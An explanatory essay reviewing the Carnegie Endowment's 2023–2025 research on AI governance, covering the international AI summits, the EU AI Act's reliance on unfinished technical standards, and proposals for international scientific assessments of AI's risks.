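# The Carnegie Endowment's research on AI governance, 2023 to 2025

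## Who did Carnegie's AI governance work, and what did they make of the AI summits?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a foreign-policy think tank, more than a century old, based in Washington with offices in cities such as Brussels and New Delhi. Between 2023 and 2025 its scholars wrote often about how governments might manage artificial intelligence (AI), covering the technical standards on which the European Union's AI Act depends, ways for scientists to advise governments on AI's risks, a new series of international AI summits, and China's AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment takes no institutional positions, so the views in this work are those of the people who signed it.

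Much of the work came from the Technology and International Affairs Program, whose staff study the governance and large-scale risks of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and what they call the information environment. They chose these fields partly because good independent analysis was scarce, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program*. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson co-direct the program. Bateman previously helped develop policy for military cyber operations at the US Defense Department, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Jon Bateman* profile.

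The staff publish long papers and short commentaries, but not all of their work is published. They also bring rivals together in private, including in Track 2 dialogues (talks between experts outside government), and run expert workshops. In July 2025, Carnegie co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai alongside China's World AI Conference, according to the *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group and frequent Carnegie partner.

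The most important authors here are Hadrien Pouget, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer. Pouget, who wrote on the European standards, had a background in technical AI research and had published papers at Oxford on testing machine-learning systems. He has since left, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Hadrien Pouget* profile. Sheehan, the China specialist, is in Carnegie's Asia Program rather than its technology program. He reads Chinese and lived in China from 2010 to 2016, working as a journalist for part of that time, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* profile. Singer, a fellow in the technology program with an Oxford doctorate in international relations, convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. He and Sheehan direct the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*, which joins the two programs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer* profile also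 lists him as lead writer of the report that informed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a focus on risks from advanced AI, is the one large backer of the AI work identified in public records. It recommended two grants, each over two years, for Sheehan's research on international AI governance. Open Philanthropy lists the first at $597,717, and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025) dates it to March 2022 and adds a second, of $443,732, in April 2025. An undated donor list, the Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs Program*, also includes Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Microsoft and agencies of five governments. It covers the program and a related cyber project together and gives no amounts, so it doesn't show who paid for which AI paper. The staff say that a century of independence protects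 them from capture by industry and government, which may well be true, though they take money from both.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings that Britain started at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 (dates from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency). Britain invited twenty-seven countries, including China, and the European Union. All of them signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks of the most capable AI systems. The summit also produced the first two AI safety institutes and a plan for a scientific report on those risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

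An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one around the time of the summit, and others followed. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford Martin memo whose thirty authors include Singer and Sheehan, reports that by January 2025 nine countries and the EU's AI Office belonged to an international network of such bodies. China did not belong, and the memo warns that summits built around the network could drive it away.

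Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, attended the Bletchley summit. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called it a "major diplomatic breakthrough". Britain had brought officials from China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, the United States and the European Union together with the heads of the AI companies, and many of the ministers and executives had never met. Cuéllar thought these new relationships arguably mattered as much as the announcements. He left open how to define the point at which a model becomes dangerous, what to do about models that anyone can download and modify, and how to check that countries keep their commitments.

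Cuéllar seems to have overstated what was agreed at Bletchley. He wrote that twenty-eight governments, including China, and the leading companies had jointly committed to safety tests before the release of advanced models. Velasco and colleagues describe two separate documents. All twenty-eight invited participants signed the general declaration on the first day, but only a smaller group of leaders agreed to the statement on testing on the second. Their account is probably the better one, since they cite the official text of the testing statement and consulted organizers of earlier summits, whereas Cuéllar was writing a week after the event. The difference matters because testing was the most concrete promise to come out of Bletchley, and fewer governments backed it than his readers would have thought. Cuéllar was also judging a summit he had helped to shape. By his own account, Carnegie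 staff had worked with the British behind the scenes, sketched out an AI institute, and pressed for both the scientific panel and the testing commitment.

South Korea and Britain organized the next summit together, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The participants were the same, but the main result came from sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia (including China), which signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They voluntarily promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the following summit in Paris. The agenda had also begun to widen from the leading laboratories towards the use of AI across the economy.

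Holden Karnofsky, a visiting scholar at Carnegie, explained the reasoning behind such frameworks that autumn in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024). Under these commitments, developers promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, they will delay it until certain protections are in place. One of his examples is a model that could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The commitments are attractive because people who disagree about whether such a model is near can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. Karnofsky had come from Open Philanthropy, which funded Sheehan, and remained on its board. He disclosed in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was married to the president of a major AI company.

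### Binding rules or a better-run forum

By late 2024 Carnegie authors were taking different positions. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe listed the many existing principles, codes, frameworks and declarations and observed that most were not binding (Csernatoni 2024). She called the summits "pageantry" because leaders announced voluntary commitments and companies could then pick which guidelines to follow. Neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul summit produced an agreement to pause high-risk development. She worried most about military uses and mass surveillance, where governments themselves have reasons to avoid oversight.

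Csernatoni's remedy was a division of labor. The summits would focus on fast-moving, high-risk technologies and push for binding treaties on them, the UN would work on unequal access to AI, and the Council of Europe would promote its existing convention on AI and human rights. Formal coordination would keep them from duplicating one another's work. She also predicted that the Paris summit would play down safety in favor of economic growth.

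Csernatoni gave no reason for the United States or China to sign a treaty on advanced AI. Such a treaty would achieve little without the countries where companies build the technology, and she doubted whether rival powers could agree on a common framework.

Velasco and colleagues published their memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and started from nearly the opposite judgment, that the first two summits had worked. They thought regular meetings had created deadlines, as when companies promised in Seoul to show their frameworks in Paris, and that the attention of presidents and prime ministers had given safety teams inside the companies more influence. They worried that the summits would drift, because each host chose the guests and topics, later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the first ones, and nobody was responsible for keeping track of what governments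 had promised. They proposed changes in five areas.

| | Practice up to early 2025 | What the memo proposed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | The host chooses | A core group of leading AI countries, with AI companies taking part, and a wider group around it | A small group reaches agreements more easily; a large one has more legitimacy |
| Agenda | The host chooses | Core members keep a multi-year plan for advanced AI; the host sets the wider program | Topics otherwise change with each host's interests |
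| Hosts | Case-by-case arrangements | Regions take turns and core countries bid, two years ahead | Hosts need time to prepare |
| Secretariat | Each host improvises | A small lasting team beside the host's own staff | Somebody has to keep records and follow up |
| Timing | Roughly once a year | Once a year, with meetings of ministers and technical experts in between | AI changes faster than an annual calendar |

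The proposal depends mostly on the split between a core group and a wider one. (The memo calls them Track 1 and Track 2, but not in the diplomatic sense.) Core members would qualify by their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent or regulation. The authors' provisional list had fifteen countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. They reasoned that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems, while the UN and others already covered AI in general.

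They knew that a core group looks like a club of rich countries deciding for everybody else. Their answer was the wider group, though it would not set the agenda on advanced AI. They also knew that too much structure could put off the leaders whose interest had made the summits work, so they did not propose a full international organization, and they left hosts with final authority over what each summit produces. Giving hosts that authority weakens the plan, because a host with little interest in safety could still let the core group's work come to nothing. Sheehan and Singer cannot be credited with every line of the memo, since they were secondary co-authors and the text stated that authorship did not imply agreement with every recommendation.

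### Paris, New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

The Paris meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 went much as Csernatoni had expected. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and added topics such as culture and the future of work. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), recalled that spending plans dominated the main stage, with France alone presenting a €109 billion commitment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, saying it would slow innovation and did too little on security.

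Washington and London's refusal to sign even a nonbinding statement put Csernatoni's binding treaties further off than when she wrote. It was also a problem for the core group that Velasco and colleagues wanted, since both countries would belong to it and could refuse just as easily there. They had written days before the Paris summit that sustained political will would matter more than any particular design, and the refusal supported their view.

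India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. About 91 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Bologa compared the text with Bletchley's and found that it never uses the words "risk" or "safety", which recur in the earlier document. It mentions "potential security aspects" in passing, then turns to voluntary measures and shared guidance. In her reading, the breadth was deliberate, and so many governments could sign because the text created no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

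A word count is a crude measure, and the summit still addressed safety. One of its seven working groups, led by Brazil and Japan, dealt with "safe and trusted" AI and planned a shared collection of tools for testing models. But the organizers had other priorities. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead officials, told Transformer for its article *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and that "the worst has not come true".

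Cuéllar, who had attended all four summits, was not alarmed by the change. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, he called the turn in Paris "predictable and reasonable". He valued New Delhi for its half a million visitors and their questions about harvests, jobs and public services, because he thought safety work needed these people if the rest of the world was to take part in it. However, he had become more critical of the companies' early commitments. He said they were a good start, but many were too general about what testing would be done, which outsiders would be involved, and who would be told when something went wrong. He also thought that people still took the risk of losing control of AI systems too lightly.

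Lucia Velasco, the memo's first author, made the opposing case to Transformer, asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss the national-security side of AI with a country far behind in developing it. Detailed discussion of a model that has started to misbehave requires a small meeting. Researchers quoted in the same article replied, in effect, that the small meetings had excluded expertise from poorer countries. Both points can be right, and a two-part summit would at least allow for both kinds of discussion. Bletchley and Seoul only partly support Velasco's case, because they differed from the later summits in more than size. Their hosts wanted to talk about safety, and the United States signed a declaration centered on it at Bletchley.

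So far governments have taken up little of the memo. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a July 2026 update written without Singer or Sheehan, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal rules, agendas set by hosts and an improvised secretariat, and they renewed the call for two tracks. Governments have, however, named hosts through 2028, Switzerland and then the United Arab Emirates, which comes close to the two years' notice that the memo wanted. The UN has also opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Now that this forum exists, a summit open to everyone and covering every topic has less to add, so the argument for a narrower one is stronger than it was in 2025.

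The Swiss do not appear to be planning a narrow summit. It will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives its two priorities as AI in the service of innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. The second returns safety to the agenda in some form, but neither singles out the most advanced systems. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of carrying out these aims, with a budget of about six million francs. Under the memo's rules, Switzerland might not have been able to host the summit, since only core members could bid and it was not on the provisional list.

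## Why did Hadrien Pouget warn that the EU AI Act depended on unfinished standards?

The EU's AI Act is binding, but legislators left most of its technical detail to standards, documents in which experts set out how to build or test a product. Hadrien Pouget began writing about this arrangement in 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. In *Institutional Context* (Pouget 2022), he argued that nobody could properly understand the Act without the older EU frameworks it borrowed from. *What Will the Role of Standards Be In AI Governance?* (Pouget 2023) explained why standards had become central to debates about AI regulation. His most detailed warning came in March 2024, in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi 2024), written with Ranj Zuhdi, a consultant on medical software. They thought AI standards were much less mature than those in comparable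 industries, for reasons that would be hard to overcome.

### How a standard gets its legal force

Apart from a short list of banned practices, the Act is strictest about "high-risk" AI systems. Some are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as surgical robots. Others have sensitive uses. The *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the examples of software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can have a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must meet the Act's essential requirements, which are broad duties on documentation, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Engineers cannot test for some of these as written, such as the requirements that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" and that its data have "appropriate statistical properties".

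Standards fill in the detail of the Act. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard, and unpaid experts on their joint AI committee write a draft. National standards bodies comment on the draft and later vote on it. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, *Standard Setting*, 2022).

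A standard carries a presumption of conformity only after this citation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities must then assume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Companies may ignore the standards and interpret the law themselves, but they lose this protection. Most will probably prefer to keep it, which gives the people who write the standards a good deal of influence over what the Act means in practice.

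The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late. The Commission has done this for medical tests, including those for HIV and the virus that causes COVID-19. It set out how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should give the test, what to measure and what results are good enough. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted similar precision for AI. Without it, they expected compliance to be expensive and enforcement inconsistent. They thought the EU had already made this mistake with its data protection law, the GDPR, whose lack of clarity was hardest on small companies.

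### A scale for injuries

In established industries, a manufacturer starts by listing the ways its product could cause harm through use or misuse. Its staff rate the severity and likelihood of each, then look up the combination in a grid. The severity and likelihood levels below are those Pouget and Zuhdi gave as typical. The verdicts are only an illustration, since manufacturers have their own policies on which risks to tolerate.

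| Severity | Unlikely | Possible (a few times in the product's life) | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant: serious injury, permanent impairment or death | Reduce | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Moderate: minor injury that needs treatment | Acceptable | Reduce | Not acceptable |
| Negligible: no injury, or temporary discomfort | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

For example, engineers might expect a drug pump's software to calculate too large a dose a few times in the pump's life. If patients would recover after treatment, the harm is moderate and its likelihood is "possible", so the manufacturer has to reduce the risk. Its engineers would look for a safer design, then add a safeguard such as a fixed maximum dose, then put a warning in the manual. If the maximum makes an overdose unlikely, the risk of moderate harm becomes "acceptable". The manufacturer still has to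 monitor the pumps it has sold and revise its estimate of the risk if it proves too low.

Software that scores job applicants might consistently give women lower scores than equally qualified men. The likelihood is easy to fill in, because this happens in every round of hiring. The severity is "negligible" however serious the discrimination is, because the scale measures bodily harm and the software causes none. A device that leaves a brief red mark on the skin would get the same severity rating. Under the policy in the table, the company could leave the software alone.

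Adding a scale for discrimination would mean deciding how bad it is to lose an interview, and whether a small disadvantage for thousands of people is worse than a large one for a few. Courts usually make such judgments, which differ from one EU country to another. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also covers about fifty rights, not only freedom from discrimination. Pouget and Zuhdi looked at the main risk management standards, including one written for AI and a US government framework. All of them require companies to record the consequences of a risk and to set criteria for accepting it, but give little help with how to do so.

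They suggested that the Commission provide some of the missing numbers. For instance, it might decide that a consistent 20 percent gap in scores between protected groups calls for further investigation when a system evaluates people for jobs. If men averaged 75 points, the company would have to investigate if women averaged 57, a gap of 24 percent, but not if they averaged 66, a gap of 12 percent. The threshold might be much lower for a system that controls access to medical services. Companies, auditors and regulators could then all check the same figure.

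A threshold like this only helps people decide when to look more closely. Applying it also requires choices that the authors left open, such as whether to compare average scores or the share of each group that gets an interview. If the company interviews only its top scorers, a 12 percent gap in average scores could still exclude most of the women. And a company can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026, providers of high-risk systems may process this sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and when other data isn't sufficient.

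### Choosing safeguards and testing them

Once engineers know how serious a risk is, they need to know what to do about it. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems and their software, defines four "safety integrity levels". Engineers choose a level based on how dangerous a failure would be, and a table lists the measures for that level. The car and medical device industries have adapted the same idea.

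Pouget and Zuhdi found only part of this in AI standards. A transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers is encouraging because it has five measurable tiers. But it does not tie them to a risk assessment, so a company can tell which tier its product has reached but not which one it needs. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had reviewed eight promising AI standards. Pouget and Zuhdi reported that it judged all eight middling or poor in maturity and detail, and foresaw problems in checking compliance with almost all of them.

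The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* was more hopeful. It found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of the Act, and that CEN and CENELEC planned European standards for many of the gaps. But good planning would not remove the technical difficulty. Engineers can take ordinary software apart and check each component, then check how the components work together. Nobody designs the inner workings of a machine-learning system by hand, and Pouget and Zuhdi compared such systems to the human body rather than an engine. People have to judge them mostly by testing, which is a weak guide to situations the testers did not try. IEC 61508 itself recommends against using AI where safety is critical.

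Regulators had nevertheless approved a lot of AI without special standards. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices received the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. More than half were for radiology. Most were narrow tools trained on closed, well-defined data, so regulators understood them well enough to judge them. This makes the warning somewhat less alarming, because knowledgeable inspectors can partly make up for vague standards. Pouget and Zuhdi seem to have drawn the same lesson, since they urged the EU to invest in AI experts for its regulators and auditors.

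Pouget and Zuhdi were more worried about general-purpose AI, meaning models such as GPT-4 that have no single intended use. Risk management standards assume an intended use, and a model would need to pass different tests as a medical adviser and as a job interviewer. Developers therefore concentrate on risks common to most uses, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, and leave much of the risk management to companies that build products on the model. Those companies often lack control over its training data and design. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted developers to give them standard information about a model's data, biases and limitations. There is a precedent in medicine, where a device maker that uses another company's software must assess it, and must add controls and tests if the documentation is inadequate.

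The Act also calls for "state of the art" protections, which the Commission takes to mean proven techniques rather than experimental ones. It was not clear that any existed for general-purpose AI. The safety policies that leading companies published for the Bletchley summit showed no agreement on the right approach, so a standards committee would have had little established practice to write down.

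### Who may decide how much unfairness is too much?

The experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set a figure like 20 percent because they thought they lacked both the expertise and the authority to interpret fundamental rights law. Civil society groups, including the consumer body ANEC and European Digital Rights, agreed that this wasn't the experts' job. The groups wanted such decisions to "remain within the remit of the democratic process", with advice from specialists in equality and in the social effects of technology.

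They also had reason to be wary of who took part in the AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants. More than half came from companies or consultancies, and only 9 percent from civil society. It put these figures to the European Commission (2025), which replied that inclusiveness was a priority. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also asked the Commission about the subject.

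Pouget and Zuhdi thought guidance from the Commission might carry the most legitimacy. The Commission could rank violations of each right by severity and work with civil society to decide what to tolerate, either in guidelines or in common specifications. This would take the decision away from a committee in which companies are the largest group, but it would only partly meet the demand for democracy. EU governments nominate the commissioners and the European Parliament approves them, but its members would not vote on a Commission guideline as they do on a law.

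Accounts of the European Commission's role since then differ. The Commission says its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and do not draft. But the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge found in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that the EU had, by its own admission, intervened to an exceptional degree, with active participation in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that this could harm the legitimacy of European standards. Such intervention also seems worse than what Pouget and Zuhdi proposed, because outsiders can at least read and criticize a published guideline.

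Pouget and colleagues, in a text that Holtman and Emborg updated in 2025, think the committee is unlikely to set any numerical limits. Food scientists can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have long experience with similar products. AI is too varied and too new for that, so the standards will probably describe a process in which experts use their judgment. If so, two companies could follow the same standard and reach different conclusions about the same hiring software.

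Some standards organizations went further and suggested that the EU should not use its product-safety framework for AI if it wanted both "subjective testing" and a high level of legal certainty. Hennessy and Mügge, borrowing a phrase from other scholars, say that the Act has a "dual soul" because it is a product law that also deals with threats to rights and democracy. The objection is persuasive for hiring software but much weaker for a surgical robot, where injury is the main concern and the old methods still help. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* is one of the works that contrast the Act with the GDPR. The EU could have followed the GDPR more closely instead, but Pouget and Zuhdi used it as their example of unclear law, and somebody would still have had to decide how large a disparity to allow.

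### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed both their original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The original deadline was probably never realistic, because the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and Pouget and Zuhdi estimate that a standard usually takes about three years.

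Legislators then postponed the rules themselves. On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted for *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring were to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained in the law's preamble that standards, common specifications, other guidance and the national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs.

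Pouget and Zuhdi had warned about similar problems two years earlier. Their prediction of inconsistent enforcement remains untested because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The delay also does not prove that they were right about its causes. Standards for medical devices and radio equipment were late too, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and unpaid experts who must reach consensus might be slow on any subject.

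So far only one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It deals with quality management, or how a company organizes, controls and documents its work on AI. ANEC's experts helped to write it, and CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Quality management is one of ten areas in the Commission's request, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its importance in saying "This standard changes everything". Pouget and Zuhdi had observed that AI standards tended to cover company processes while staying vague on technical matters. In October the other standards, including those on accuracy, robustness and data, were still in development.

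The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI by then. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity. The authors' advice on adapting general AI standards to particular industries has fared better, whether or not they had any influence. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should request documents that build on both the AI standards and those for regulated products, and AI in machinery will come mainly under machinery law.

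The extra time may not be enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and blames the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems. Pouget and Zuhdi had accepted the demands but objected to the lack of detail. If Raposo is right, finished standards would make the law clearer but not much cheaper to obey. Companies also need time to put standards into practice. Pouget and colleagues thought they should ideally have about a year, which for hiring software would have meant having the standards by the beginning of December 2026.

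## How did Carnegie and Oxford want the world to assess AI's risks?

Pouget also worked on a more basic problem than standards, which was that governments wanting to negotiate about the most advanced AI had no agreed account of its risks. In July 2024 Carnegie and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a private workshop on how scientists might provide one. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) published the resulting ideas that August in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The twenty-four authors included Jon Bateman, Scott Singer and Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford group. They stated that being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every point.

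They thought agreement among scientists had been a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it does not guarantee that governments will act. They expected AI to be harder than climate change because its effects are more difficult to measure and predict, and because governments have more strategic interests at stake.

### The report from Bletchley

The main attempt so far was the scientific report now called the International AI Safety Report. Britain had commissioned it at Bletchley, with Yoshua Bengio in charge. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* page. Its writers summarize existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it brings, and how well anyone can test it and make it safer. Representatives of thirty countries, the EU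 and the UN could comment on the interim version and record dissent, but Bengio had the final word.

Pouget and colleagues considered it the most significant step yet towards a global understanding of these risks. (One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped to write it.) They also saw four limits:

- **Scope.** It covered only advanced general-purpose AI, and so left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already had large effects on people's lives.
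- **Focus on risk.** Many governments cared at least as much about AI's benefits. Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the tone was "excessively negative".
- **Inclusiveness.** Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and Britain had set the procedures alone.
- **Sources.** The writers relied on published work. They had no way to use classified material or companies' private data, or to hear from the public.

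### Why two reports

Fixing each of these limits would have drawbacks. Covering the benefits and everyday uses of AI would please countries that worry more about missing out on the technology than about its dangers, among which the authors counted China and France. But a broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might lose interest if they thought it was diluting the discussion of risk.

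Peer review is too slow for AI research, so an up-to-date report has to use unreviewed papers and company data. Vetting these takes skilled scientists who are free to use their own judgment. But governments are more likely to accept findings that their own officials helped to write, and officials bring political interests. Critics have accused the UN's climate panel, for example, of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

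The authors concluded that no single organization could manage all this, and proposed two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering a wide range of AI's risks and benefits, with governments closely involved in writing it. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the scientists' list of questions but would have no control over the answers. This second report would continue Bengio's work, with a permanent home, lasting funds and more countries involved.

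They wanted the UN's report and the scientists' yearly report to be linked but not dependent on each other. The UN could sign an agreement that formally requested each yearly report as material for its own, and the two teams could share advisers and hold events together. But the scientists should never have to wait for a UN negotiation before publishing. The UN also should not use the yearly report as its only source on advanced AI, since governments with no part in it might then reject the UN's findings as well. They thought a good report could have influence even without a formal link, and cited the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and the UN later drew on.

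### How much control should governments have?

For the UN report, the authors compared three existing bodies.

| UN body | What governments do | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 195 states approve the summary line by line | Findings pass directly into national and international policy | Five to seven years for each cycle; growing politicization |
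| Biodiversity platform (IPBES) | States set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail | Flexible working groups; can use government reports and indigenous knowledge | Less consistent and less relevant to policy |
| Committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR) | States supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve them | General Assembly resolutions still lend its reports legitimacy | Works partly because the science is stable and the committee avoids economics |

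Carnegie and Oxford recommended a body like the IPCC and thought the radiation committee the least suitable model for AI. But they conceded that the IPCC might be too ambitious a model, because similar bodies founded later had not gained the same standing, the IPCC was becoming more political, and intergovernmental institutions were often deadlocked.

The IPCC's timetable is an even bigger problem, because a UN report that began in 2025 and followed it would appear between 2030 and 2032. Carnegie and Oxford argued that the process is valuable in itself, because the officials who negotiate the text also work on AI policy at home and in other forums. That argument is persuasive for climate change, where the main findings of one report usually still hold when the next appears. But officials working on AI could spend years approving a chapter about systems that nobody uses any more. The yearly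 report would supply newer findings, but governments would not have approved them.

Trager and two colleagues later proposed a faster procedure in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). Fifteen to twenty experts would write a report every year, and a council of forty member states would approve it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or at least 27 votes, so no government could block the report alone. The drawback is that 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding over the scientists' objections.

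### Three possible hosts

Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates to host the yearly report: the network of AI safety institutes; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose thirty-eight member countries are mostly wealthy; and the International Science Council, a nongovernmental body that coordinates scientific organizations. They defined "robustness" as a host's ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes among its members or funders.

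| | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain: expert staff and close ties to industry, but young and uneven | Mixed: they oversee companies, but governments fund them | Strong: few members and mostly technical work | Weak: a small and mainly rich group |
| OECD | Strong: long record of yearly expert reports | Mixed: balanced expert groups, but member governments decide by consensus | Mixed: members are fairly close, but already differ on advanced AI | Mixed: has partners beyond its members, but China might not join as an equal |
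| International Science Council | Uncertain: new to AI and short of money for it | Strong: nongovernmental, though funders may have influence | Mixed: depends on who pays | Strong: wide membership and close ties to the UN |

The authors presented these ratings as a first indication and named no winner, although they called the OECD arguably more reliable than the network. The "strong" rating for the network's robustness has held up least well. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the network's American member had no head and was moving closer to the White House. The authors had assumed that trouble would come from disputes between countries, but this trouble came from inside one. They had mentioned domestic politics but counted it against the institutes' independence rather than the network's robustness.

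They advised against making the UN responsible for the yearly report. Its staff would have too many other subjects to cover and would know less about advanced AI than Britain's safety institute, which had supported Bengio's team. The politics of the UN's own report might also affect the independent one. But they conceded that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. This fallback is odd because they had also warned that scientists working alone under the UN might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. It makes sense only if the UN's universal membership is very valuable even when governments do not approve the text.

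### Getting data out of companies

Any host would need information that companies keep private, such as test results, usage figures, and the harms they have observed. Industry produced 51 of the most notable AI models in 2023 and academia produced 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site.

Pouget and colleagues suggested using trusted intermediaries, which could be public bodies or nonprofit coalitions. Companies would send data to an intermediary under agreed rules about its use. The intermediary would filter and combine the data and remove identifying details before passing it to scientists or publishing it. For instance, several companies might each report how often users had sought help with a cyberattack, and the public would see only the total. To get accurate reports, governments could make some of them compulsory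 or adopt "safe harbor" rules that protect a company from penalties over what it discloses. Safety institutes seemed well placed to act as intermediaries, though companies might deal differently with an institute that could also punish them.

This is the least developed part of the plan. The evidence that companies would cooperate was one workshop participant's remark. Combining the data would also hide some of what scientists most need to know, since a reassuring total could conceal one dangerous model. But the plan addressed a real need. Two years later, members of the UN's new scientific panel found that government experts still mainly received the test data that developers chose to share.

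### What the UN created

The UN General Assembly founded that panel in August 2025. Its forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer, according to the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter briefs when they see a need. They may not recommend policies or cover military AI. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chairs.

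The panel's subject matter is broad, as the 2024 paper recommended for the UN, but the role of governments is almost the opposite of what the paper recommended. Governments appoint the members and may question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but the panel's findings don't need UN approval. Even the radiation committee, the model the authors liked least, lets governments review drafts.

Governments had argued about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but the outcome fits his account. His account also puts the researchers from Washington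 and Oxford closer to the developing countries than to their own governments on this question.

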